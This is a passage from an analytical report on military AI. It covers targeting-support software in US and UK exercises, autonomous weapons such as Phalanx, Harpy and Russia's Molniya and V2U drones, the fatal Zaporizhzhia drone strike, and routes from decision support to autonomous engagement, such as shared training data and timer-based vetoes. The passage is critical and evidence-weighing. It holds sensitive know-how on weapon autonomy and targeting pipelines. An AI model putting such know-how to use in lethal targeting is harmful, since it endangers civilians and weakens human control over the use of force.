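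Real use may still be well short of the goal. Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, told GZERO Media (2026) that MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards, or roughly 200 an hour. She also described an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. Probasco, by contrast, heard of operators who switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy had dropped. Both stories are anecdotes, and an exercise that recorded how often people reject correct and incorrect detections could show which is more typical.

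### Project Convergence

The 20-minute baseline comes from Project Convergence, a series of Army demonstrations that began in the Arizona desert in 2020. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement. Satellites photographed the area, and a program called Prometheus, running at a ground station in Washington state, picked out targets from the images. A second program, Firestorm, recommended a long-range cannon. Operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away. Finding the target and sending the order took less time than the shell's flight.

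The U.S. Army became known for cutting the process "from 20 minutes to 20 seconds", but accounts differ on what was timed. Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* reports one version, from General Mike Murray, who led the Army's modernisation command. The Army published another.

| Source | What the clock covered | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | Collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to fire | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
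| Breaking Defense | Detecting a target to opening fire | Tens of minutes | Less than 20 seconds |
| U.S. Army | Relaying data to the soldier | Almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds |

In the last row, the relay alone takes longer than the whole process does in the other two, so the 20 seconds was probably a best case. Officials told C4ISRNET that the time depended on the network's quality and number of links.

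The demonstrations were also small, with two sensors, two weapons and two targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*. Roque writes in *Lessons learned* that a reporter who attended saw "multiple misfires along the way". Prometheus was still having trouble with accuracy, and operators sometimes sent a drone to confirm what it had found, a step that can hardly fit into 20 seconds.

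A person approved each shot, so the 20 seconds included the approval. This was easy in Arizona, where everyone knew the targets were valid. An officer who had to work out whether a vehicle belonged to the enemy would need far longer.

### Plans written by software

The US Air Force has tested a later step, working out how to attack. Its DASH experiments in Las Vegas give companies two weeks to build tools that suggest plans, then compare the results with those of military staff working without them. A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, chained three kinds of tool together.

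| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what to do about battlefield problems | Baseline | Seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for each target | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds, some unworkable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan an operation with supporting forces | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% viable for the best tool |
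| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 1 assignment in 50–60 minutes | 5 or 6 assignments |

DASH 2 is the clearest case of fast but unworkable plans. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gives the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can block the sensor's view of the target. He concludes that people will have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

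Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, though the Air Force said a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of 300 plans would be invalid. An officer who gave each plan ten seconds would need 50 minutes to read them all, about three times as long as people took to write three plans themselves. The tools rank their suggestions, so in practice the officer would see only the few plans ranked highest.

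The speed figures for DASH 2 don't agree either. Going from 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold improvement, but Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, called it sixteenfold. One participant told DefenseScoop that the task had taken about 10 minutes without AI. The figures may cover different parts of the work.

The software's win in DASH 3 may be less decisive than it looks. The Air Force's official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, which favours the software. Ohlund gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.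 Everyone got about 20 pages of briefing material, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company behind the 97 percent result had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its tool could read them.

The 97 percent figure is not evidence that the tools could handle clouds. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers added events such as airfield closures by hand. Producing such plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that forces can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

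The MASH figures in the table come from one captain, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, who compared the team's output with its performance a week earlier. The team had also had a week's practice in between. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* explains that staff in DASH 1 also worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Some of the improvement could have come from practice. Giving half the teams the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

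Chaining tools together, as MASH did, can also compound their errors. If each of three tools gives a valid answer 90 percent of the time and later tools can't correct earlier mistakes, about 73 percent of the final plans will be valid (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The Air Force was still analysing the data when it announced the results.

### Why exercise results don't carry over easily

The organisers of an exercise make sure there is a target to find. In real surveillance, nearly everything in view is something else, so a detector that does well in an exercise can do badly in use. For example, software might find 90 percent of missile launchers and wrongly label 1 percent of other vehicles as launchers. The numbers below are invented.

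| | Exercise | Open country |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 50 | 10 |
| Other vehicles present | 50 | 10,000 |
| Launchers found | 45 | 9 |
| False alarms | 0 or 1 | 100 |
| Share of detections that are correct | About 99% | About 8% |

An officer who learned to trust the software in the exercise would be wrong to trust the same software in open country.

Another gap in these exercises is deception. In the first Scarlet Dragon, finding an inflatable tank counted as a success, but in a war it would be a decoy, and the Marines would have wasted a missile on it. The published results also hardly cover civilians. DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the factors a battle manager weighs when choosing a weapon, but the Air Force reported speed, the number of plans and their validity, with no estimate of civilian harm.

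The people who run these tests usually want the technology to succeed. Henley's *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain* reports that, after an Air Force trial of MSS in December 2024, the lead planner said the team expected the data to "ultimately show" that AI helped. The results may still be correct, but that expectation is a reason to look closely at the baseline. A trial in June 2025 had a better design, in which operators drew up plans without relying on MSS and observers compared these with the software's suggestions. The planner told AFCEA, a military communications association, that the team had designed the scenario to test accuracy more than quantity.

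Britain's 2025 Asgard trial combined targeting software with new attack drones, so the cause of any improvement can be hard to identify. If a unit hits targets sooner in such a trial, the software may have found them faster, or the drones may have been closer than the guns. To measure how much each contributed, the army would have to test the software with the old weapons, and the drones without the software.

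### Moving data and making judgments

Much of the time that these exercises remove was never spent thinking. In Project Convergence, Firestorm replaced phone calls that operators would otherwise have made to check that two weapons weren't firing at the same target. Coordinates also skipped a slow relay through higher headquarters, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Army’s Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War*. (The relay may have given a senior officer a chance to object, so skipping it isn't always harmless.)

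Air campaigns have even more paperwork to remove. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a planning cycle, dating from the Vietnam War, that takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the first flights. Staff run much of it on spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters can end up with different versions. If someone moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. Software that keeps everyone on the same list would make the process both faster and safer.

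Saving time on messages carries a different escalation risk from saving time on decisions. An army might take 20 minutes to answer an attack, with 17 spent passing messages and three spent deciding. If software cuts the message time to 20 seconds, the army can respond in 3 minutes 20 seconds and its commander still has three minutes to think. If the army then cuts the decision to 20 seconds as well, it saves less than three more minutes but loses most of its chance to notice that the attack was a mistake. Faster messages affect escalation indirectly, by giving the enemy less time between blows, while a rushed decision weakens the army's best opportunity to hold fire.

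CSIS agrees with MSS's supporters that the software saves time without making judgments worse. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also favour wider use of such software but are less sure. They warn that commanders who see how quickly it moves information may underestimate how much time and how many people a difficult judgment still needs. Automation bias may also discourage officers from cross-checking information.

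Total times such as "20 minutes to 20 seconds" cannot settle this disagreement, because they combine both kinds of saving. The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour is more worrying than a faster data link because it sets a pace for the people as well as the network. An army could test how that pace affects its officers' decisions by hiding decoys, ambulances and friendly vehicles among the detections, then comparing how many the officers approve as targets when they have 72 seconds for each decision and when they have ten minutes.

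## Autonomous engagement in weapons already used

With the targeting software in those exercises, a person still decides whether to take each shot. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can fire without a person's approval, and Ukraine now reports cheap Russian drones that find their own targets. These weapons are the best evidence against the claim that armed forces use AI mainly for intelligence and targeting support. The evidence is weaker if a weapon only follows a target that a person chose, or if it doesn't use AI.

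### Automatic fire in air defence

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US and allied warships, is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, its radar searches the sky, its computer checks the speed and course of each object, and the gun fires at anything that behaves like an incoming missile. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last five kilometres in about 17 seconds, which leaves hardly any time for a sailor to report it and an officer to approve the shot.

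Aegis, the combat system on larger US warships, can do the same at longer range. Officers decide beforehand which kinds of object it may attack. In its most automatic setting, it launches missiles at anything that fits those rules unless the crew intervenes. Patriot's auto-fire mode is the equivalent on land. According to Scharre's 2016 report, at least 30 countries had defences that people only supervise, so autonomous engagement has long been routine in this kind of defence.

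Most of these systems do not use machine learning. They apply rules that engineers wrote about speed, height and course. Such rules work at sea because few harmless things fly low and fast towards a warship. No similar rule distinguishes a soldier's pickup truck from a farmer's, which is one reason automatic fire was limited to air defence for so long.

Governments also accepted these weapons within narrow limits. They defend one ship or base, mostly against missiles and aircraft, and a crew nearby can switch them off. Directive 3000.09 exempts such local defences from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons, provided they attack objects and not people. These limits do not prevent every mistake. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. Four rounds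 hit the Missouri, but nobody was hurt and the incident ended there.

The Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone in Scharre's comparison, attacks by equally simple rules. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to hit. It compares each radar signal with a stored list and dives at the source of a match. The crew chooses only the area, and the Harpy selects the target. Israel was exporting it to China and other countries in the 1990s, long before neural networks could recognise a tank. A radar signal usually comes from something military, though not always from the enemy. Unlike an interception, a Harpy strike also gives the enemy something to retaliate for.

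The claim that armed forces have made little use of autonomous weapons is therefore false if taken literally. It is more plausible if limited to weapons that use machine learning to attack people and vehicles on the ground, though the war in Ukraine is now testing even that narrower claim.

### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a small Russian attack plane made of foam and plywood. Volunteers designed it in garages, and the state later paid for mass production, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Its first version, which appeared at the front in May 2024, had little autonomy.

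On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reconstructed the attack for the New York Times from accounts of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage.

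By that account, people chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. They also loaded it with pictures of the terrain for navigating by landmarks and with software trained to recognise certain kinds of target. Close to the station, the software reportedly picked the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone never reached them because it failed to get around a nearby building.

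Whether the drone selected its own target depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, people selected it and the software chose only which part to hit. Russia's Lancet drone reportedly does something similar when it aims at the weak points of a vehicle that an operator has picked. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it. It would help to know whether the drone would have attacked tanks at another station if it had found those first. A drone that attacks any tank it recognises is fully selecting its own targets, while one that searches only a small area its operators have marked leaves much more of the choice to them.

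In either case, the three people died because somebody sent a drone carrying explosives to a petrol station in a city and it flew badly, not because the software targeted them. A pilot watching the video might have avoided the wall or aborted the attack, but Russian pilots and planners have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians without this software.

### What the wreckage can prove

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons investigators gave for believing that the drones were autonomous. Most of them have another possible explanation.

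| Clue | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | No pilot steered the drone at the end | It was flying to fixed coordinates |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer | It had enough power to recognise objects | The computer was only for navigation |
| Terrain pictures on the module | It navigated by camera | Cruise missiles have done this since the 1980s |
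| Code listing types of target | It searched for objects such as propane tanks | Experts misread the code, or this drone was not using that function |

The code is the only direct evidence of target selection. Investigators could read it because the module had no encryption, but outsiders know its contents only from Ukrainian officials. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer was a Jetson Orin, but the photographs showed modules from two other drones. Meduza points out that the New York Times article has no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed three people.

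The choice of computer adds a little support. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study, explains that a hobbyist computer the size of a credit card is enough to navigate by camera or follow a target an operator has chosen. Some Molniya drones already carry a cheap navigation unit of that kind. Designers who pay several hundred dollars for an Nvidia Jetson module probably want the drone to detect and classify objects too. They may want this in more than one weapon, since Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports the same module in several types. The module from a new S-71M cruise missile was made in March 2025, years after Western governments restricted such exports to Russia.

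Ukraine has reasons to stress the danger, including its campaign to stop Western chips from reaching Russian weapons. But the claim that Russia wants autonomous weapons and is trying them out also comes from Russia. In August 2026 its deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said the military was paying special attention to AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). He said this at a training ground where he was also promoting interceptor drones, and he may have been exaggerating.

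Russia is therefore probably attacking with drones that choose their own targets near the end of the flight, though it is less certain that this particular drone did so.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U, a Russian loitering munition that also carries a Jetson Orin, is a better candidate for a fully autonomous weapon because its operators might choose only a search area. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, says the V2U can use AI to search for and select targets, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Russia has reportedly sent V2Us out in groups of two to about six.

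CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Its strongest evidence is that the V2U drones Ukrainian technicians examined lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them. The drones also seem to recognise each other by painted markings, which lets a group coordinate without radio.

But United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reports that an operator can take manual control of a V2U through a Ukrainian mobile-phone SIM card. Perhaps the technicians examined different batches. Or crews may control some flights and leave others to the software, in which case a SIM card in a wrecked V2U does not show whether a crew or the software picked its last target.

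The V2U's software can probably recognise some targets much better than others. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* judges that it could detect armoured vehicles and howitzers quite easily because little else looks like them. But both armies also drive ordinary civilian vehicles to the front, and software has little evidence that these are military unless the camera records uniformed soldiers climbing in.

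People are even harder to identify. Serhii Beskrestnov, a drone expert who advises President Zelensky, has said that Russian software can recognise a soldier by his weapon, according to an article by Скубей (2026) for the Russian state broadcaster RT, *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*. If he is right, this rule will often work, but the software will also pick out an armed policeman and may miss that a soldier is trying to surrender.

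Bondar writes in a CSIS study that Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, but has also called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths. Both can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented the deaths in enough detail.

### Two earlier claims

The best-known earlier claim of autonomous killing comes from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar a year earlier. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or had selected a target without such a link. The manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack.

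The other claim comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center. He says that around mid-2024, ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar in Ukraine, cut their communications and entered "Terminator mode", in which they were to attack any target they found in a set area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the story. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers inferred that the quadcopters had killed them. That inference is weak because the area was heavily contested and soldiers there were dying from many other causes.

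Ukraine has since gone further in testing. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, Kramer (2026) reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said a drone that chooses targets without any radio link had taken part in strikes in occupied Crimea. The drone had not gone into mass production. Ukraine's official policy still leaves the final decision to a person, so the policy no longer reliably shows what its forces have tried.

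### Ukrainian drones that follow a pilot's choice

Most Ukrainian AI weapons use terminal guidance, not autonomous engagement, because a person selects the target and the software only steers the weapon to it. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, who steers by video from its nose camera, clicks on a vehicle. The software then tracks the vehicle and steers towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. Breaking Defense (2025) gives the usual distance for this last stretch as 100 to 1,000 metres.

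Early versions followed a patch of pixels and could lose the target when it drove into shadow. Newer ones recognise the vehicle itself, so they follow it better and have part of what they would need to choose a target. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* quotes the head of one company, who says that his modules, which cost about $70, raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. He sells the modules, and the results were preliminary. If the figures are right, hitting ten targets takes about 13 drones instead of 50.

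*AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) describes a test that shows how a pilot's choice of target can become less exact. A pilot marked points near a minivan as it drove in and out of some trees, and the software moved the aim onto the minivan. This only corrected a bad click, because there was one vehicle in the clearing. If a military truck had been parked beside the minivan, the same correction would have determined which of them to attack.

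The testers also had colleagues walk around pretending to be Russian soldiers. The software found one of them, locked on and waited for the pilot to order a strike or call it off. Officials at SkyFall, the company running the test, insist on the pilot's confirmation. Varenikova writes that this requirement is now an ethical limit more than a technical one, although the software still has great difficulty telling friendly soldiers from enemies.

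The engineers disagree about how hard the remaining step, removing the operator, would be. Molfar argues that existing hardware and software could already do it. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of a Ukrainian company that makes drone guidance modules, points out that Tesla has spent ten years and enormous sums on self-driving cars without making one that people can fully trust. They probably have different capabilities in mind, since a drone that attacks anything resembling a truck is fairly easy to build, and one that reliably attacks the right truck is harder.

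### Interceptor drones

Interceptors target the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. SkyFall makes one called the P1-Sun Long, with software trained on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions. In the test that Varenikova watched, the software detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until he could recognise it, then ordered the interceptor to follow it. Once the interceptor was near enough, he pressed a button to start the final attack.

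The software therefore proposed the target and a person approved it twice. Another company, MaXon, has automated 95 percent of an interception, according to Fedorov, but an operator still selects the target and authorises the attack. The percentage is a poor measure of human control because the remaining 5 percent includes the decision to use force.

SkyFall is also testing interceptors that would launch automatically when radar detects an attack. If such an interceptor then attacked its target without human approval, it would be a cheap, airborne counterpart to Phalanx. It would also have some of the advantages that made Phalanx acceptable, since a Shahed carries no crew and looks fairly distinctive. But an interceptor flies much farther from the people it protects than a Phalanx shell does, and other aircraft may be in the same airspace.

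### How common is autonomy in 2026?

The last good count is for 2024, when Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones. Bondar could confirm that about 10,000 of them, or roughly half a percent, had AI guidance. That figure is a minimum and includes AI guidance of any kind. Almost all such guidance follows a target that a pilot has chosen.

The share of drones with AI has certainly grown. AI terminal guidance spread to short-range FPV drones on a large scale from 2025 and to longer-range winged drones in 2026, according to Trench Art. In *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts more than 70 AI systems in use and sets a goal of putting computer vision and AI on every drone at the front. But the 70 are types of system, each of which might be on 50 drones or 50,000, and the ministry does not say what share of drones now has AI.

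For weapons that select their own targets, the available evidence is even thinner.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode | The weapon, under supervision | At least 30 countries had supervised defences of this kind by 2016 |
| Harpy | The weapon, within an area its crew chose | In service with several countries |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | About 0.5 percent of Ukrainian orders in 2024; many more now |
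| SkyFall's AI interceptor | Software proposes, the pilot approves | Dozens of hits from November 2025 to June 2026, among thousands of interceptions |
| V2U | Reportedly the weapon | Seen in groups of two to about six |
| Molniya with a Jetson | People choose the site, the weapon reportedly chooses the object | Tests in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026 |
| Ukraine's self-targeting drone | The weapon | Tests in Crimea, no mass production |

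If "dozens" means fewer than 100 and "thousands" means at least 2,000, AI assisted in less than 5 percent of the interceptions, and a pilot still approved the targets in those cases. Beskrestnov says Ukraine does not yet use self-targeting drones on a mass scale. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) likewise describes military AI as still mainly human-in-the-loop.

Few of the drones flown in this war probably select their own ground targets, perhaps well under 1 percent. This estimate rests on scattered reports and could be wrong for Russia, which has little reason to publish numbers. The share of drones with AI guidance will also become a less useful indicator of autonomous targeting as it rises. Ukraine could reach its goal of 100 percent with pilots still choosing every target, and one software update could then let many of those drones select targets without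 a pilot.

### The case for autonomy under jamming

The main military argument for these weapons is that jamming cuts a drone off from anyone who could approve its attack. Staying in radio contact can also give away a pilot's position, and Kramer reports that both armies now treat drone pilots as prime targets. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia, and SkyFall says it finds training enough skilled pilots harder than making 50,000 interceptors a month. Letting one pilot supervise several drones at once would ease the shortage of pilots.

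These are good reasons for terminal guidance, which lets the pilot choose the target before the link fails, but weaker reasons for letting the drone choose it. Near the front, pilots can also fly drones on a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect.

Moving targets far behind the lines are a harder case. Molfar explains that without a satellite network like Starlink or a chain of relays, an army can attack only places whose coordinates it already knows. A drone that searches an area on its own can also hunt trucks and missile launchers, and Molfar thinks this is why Russia is deliberately moving towards full autonomy. Ukraine has tested an alternative in which a reconnaissance drone photographs a target from every side and sends the pictures to an attack drone, which then looks for that object. The pilot could then choose the target when the attack drone is still 100 kilometres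 or more away, instead of in the last kilometre, though this would not help much if the target drove away in the meantime.

Molfar adds that a 25 percent error rate would not matter much, because cheap drones can make up for it in numbers. That is true if the failed drones explode in a field. But if they attack the wrong targets, 100 drones could attack 25 wrong objects, and sending more would add to the harm.

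Some experts argue that weapons should be required to have AI because, unlike a shell, a drone with a camera can at least look at what it is about to hit. The advantage depends on what the drone is looking for, and in Zaporizhzhia the software was reportedly meant to find propane tanks in a city.

Russia chose to test such drones in a city, contrary to the forecast that fear of mistakes would at first confine them to trenches. Ukraine is very unlikely to let its long-range drones choose targets soon, according to the Kyiv Independent, because they spend so long over Russian cities. Fear of mistakes restrains only commanders who care about the people harmed, and Russian commanders in Zaporizhzhia apparently cared little about them.

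### Warnings from the UN and the Red Cross

In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly urged states to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons by 2026. States have not done so. *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) reports that Russian and US diplomats weakened a UN text on the subject in September 2026.

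Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross team on the law of arms and warfare, told Gault that he wants to ban only certain categories of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Since 2021 the Red Cross has asked for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and on those that target people. It would allow others if they attacked only military objects, for a limited time and in a limited area where there are no civilians, under effective supervision.

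Phalanx at sea already nearly meets those conditions. The same conditions would make the reported "Terminator mode" illegal because its targets included people. The Molniya was reportedly looking for objects, so the ban on targeting people would not apply, but an attack on a petrol station in a city would still break the restrictions. The rules would therefore cover the Zaporizhzhia strike even if lawyers never agreed whether the drone or its operators had selected the target.

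Proving a violation would be difficult. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone with no data link may leave no video or operator's log. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code only because it was unencrypted, and Russia could easily encrypt it.

### Have machines fought machines?

None of these cases shows automated weapons on both sides provoking each other to attack. The closest thing is the contest between drones and interceptors. Russia has been fitting Shaheds with evasion systems, and Beskrestnov says Russia has started training V2Us to dodge Ukrainian interceptors. Ukraine uses AI in automated gun turrets, according to *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект* (Костенко, 2026). A drone and an interceptor may keep changing course in response to each other, faster than a pilot could follow.

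This combat happens at machine speed, but it ends when one drone hits the other or runs out of battery. The dodge does not trigger the launch of another Shahed, because people in Russia decide when to send the next wave.

Small Wars Journal predicts that swarms able to attack without approval would push opponents to automate their defences, until software on both sides caused a "flash crash" on the battlefield. Defences are already being automated on a small scale, with SkyFall testing automatic launch in response to waves of Shaheds. A flash crash would also require weapons that strike back without human approval, such as a system that traced an attack drone to its launch site and sent another drone to kill the crew. Both armies have a motive to build such a system, because drone crews are already among the most valuable targets at the front.

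## How targeting software can lead to autonomous engagement

An army that wanted to trace enemy drones to their crews and strike back automatically could build most of the system from its targeting software. Such programs already detect objects in video, put them on a shared map and suggest a weapon for each, so the army would mainly need to authorize them to fire.

Autonomous weapons can develop without decision support software, as Phalanx and the Harpy did, but the software could still be a shortcut to autonomous engagement. Armies can reuse its detection models on drones, reduce an officer's approval to a chance to object, let weapons carry on when jamming cuts the link to their operators, or let software agents give the order to fire.

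### The same data on a screen and in a drone

A detection model learns from labelled frames, which are video stills where someone has drawn a box around each object and named it. The trained model can mark a howitzer on an officer's screen or guide a drone towards it.

Ukraine uses the same data to train targeting software and drones. The defence ministry's Avengers Labs platform gives drone developers 5 million labelled frames, mostly from Delta, and these also trained the software that marks targets in Delta's video. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft among the targets. It also describes two common uses for the resulting models. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch. In the other, an uncrewed system enters an assigned area,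 detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic".

That logic could make a scout drone send back a picture or an attack drone dive at a target. The ministry doesn't say which, and only the attack drone would be an autonomous weapon.

The head start is very valuable to developers, mainly because of the footage. If one frame takes 30 seconds to label (an invented figure), 5 million frames would take about 42,000 hours, a year's work for 21 people. A well-funded company could afford the labeling, but it could not easily film the front for years. The ministry says private companies would find it virtually impossible to build a dataset of this size and quality.

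Developers then have to fit the model onto a drone. Ukrainian companies tend to train small models, which run quickly on cheap onboard chips, on small datasets, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The military can select the relevant data for them, since a model that looks for howitzers doesn't need to be trained on pictures of Shaheds.

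The entry conditions in the ministry's summary concern ownership, sanctions and ties to Russia. They do not cover what a drone may do once it has detected something. The full terms are in a Cabinet resolution.

Allies also want the data, and Britain gained access to Avengers Labs in August 2026. Janes reports two initial projects, one to turn fibre-optic cables into sensors and one to develop low-power AI chips for uncrewed systems. A US company, Enabled Intelligence, offers approved users a separate library of Ukrainian drone video. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (2026) mentions drones that recognise and strike targets autonomously among the library's possible uses. Enabled Intelligence also has a contract worth up to $708 million with the NGA, according to RBC-Ukraine, and the NGA has produced computer-vision models for Maven. Nobody has said that the Ukrainian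 footage goes to Maven, but the same company could supply data for both autonomous drones and targeting software.

Surveillance data do not transfer perfectly to attack drones, because a surveillance drone watches a vehicle from high up for minutes, while an attack drone sees it from a low angle for a few seconds. A box marked "truck" also doesn't show who is driving. A duty officer who sees the box on a screen can find that out before anyone fires. Shared data therefore help most with recognition, which is only part of choosing a target.

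### From approval to veto

The difference between approval and a veto matters most when the officer does nothing.

Suppose software proposes 100 targets an hour, of which ten are wrong, and an officer has time to check 40. If every attack needs the officer's approval, the other 60 wait. If attacks go ahead unless the officer vetoes them within a time limit, those 60 happen unchecked, and on average six of them hit the wrong thing. A programmer could turn the first arrangement into the second by adding a timer, without any new sensor or weapon.

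Decision support could also give armies an argument for making that change. If officers approve 99 percent of the software's proposals, dropping the approval step would seem to save time and change very few decisions. But officers could approve at that rate either because they trust excellent software or because they have stopped looking, and the army could tell which only by checking the targets independently.

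Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, already considers the human in the loop an illusion. He told UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the software. In his view, an operator who rightly disagrees with it changes nothing. This is too strong, because an operator who refuses to bomb a bus can save its passengers. His claim is more convincing as a description of operators' incentives, since superiors will notice when a launcher escapes but may never learn that an operator prevented a mistake.

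Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have safeguards, including a guarantee that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". American rules are much more permissive. The Congressional Research Service explains that a commander can exercise the "human judgment" Directive 3000.09 calls for by assessing the situation and deploying a weapon that then operates by itself.

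A stricter US law might not change this. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would require operator supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe for taking manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A weapon that fires unless somebody objects could meet all these requirements.

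Hasty approval of targets is well documented, especially in Gaza, but no public source describes the use of a ground-attack targeting program that fires when a timer runs out.

### When the link fails

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact with its operator, for example through jamming, must not select and attack anything that an operator had not already selected.

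The rule is easy to apply to a parked aircraft. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. Just Security reports that the drones had enough AI to keep adjusting their course after losing the signal, and to identify and prioritise targets. It is unclear how much of the choice this left to the software, but the bombers were stationary.

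A truck-mounted launcher is harder because it can move after the officer selects it. If it can drive off at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction, it could be anywhere within about 35 square kilometres after five minutes and 314 after fifteen. After fifteen minutes, an officer who approved an attack on one launcher has in effect approved an attack on whatever launcher the drone finds in an area the size of a large city. Roads and woods would reduce the area to search, but it would still grow quickly with delay.

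Targeting software could reduce this problem by getting a fresh target position to the drone before the link fails, which would make autonomous engagement less necessary. But it can also encourage armies to attack moving targets that they would once have left alone, and in some of those attacks the link will fail before the drone reaches its target.

Jamming would push armies towards autonomy even if they had no targeting software. The autonomy of Russia's V2U drone seems to come more from its onboard computer and the wish to avoid radio than from any program at headquarters. Although lost radio links explain autonomous weapons well, they give little support to the claim that such weapons grow out of decision support.

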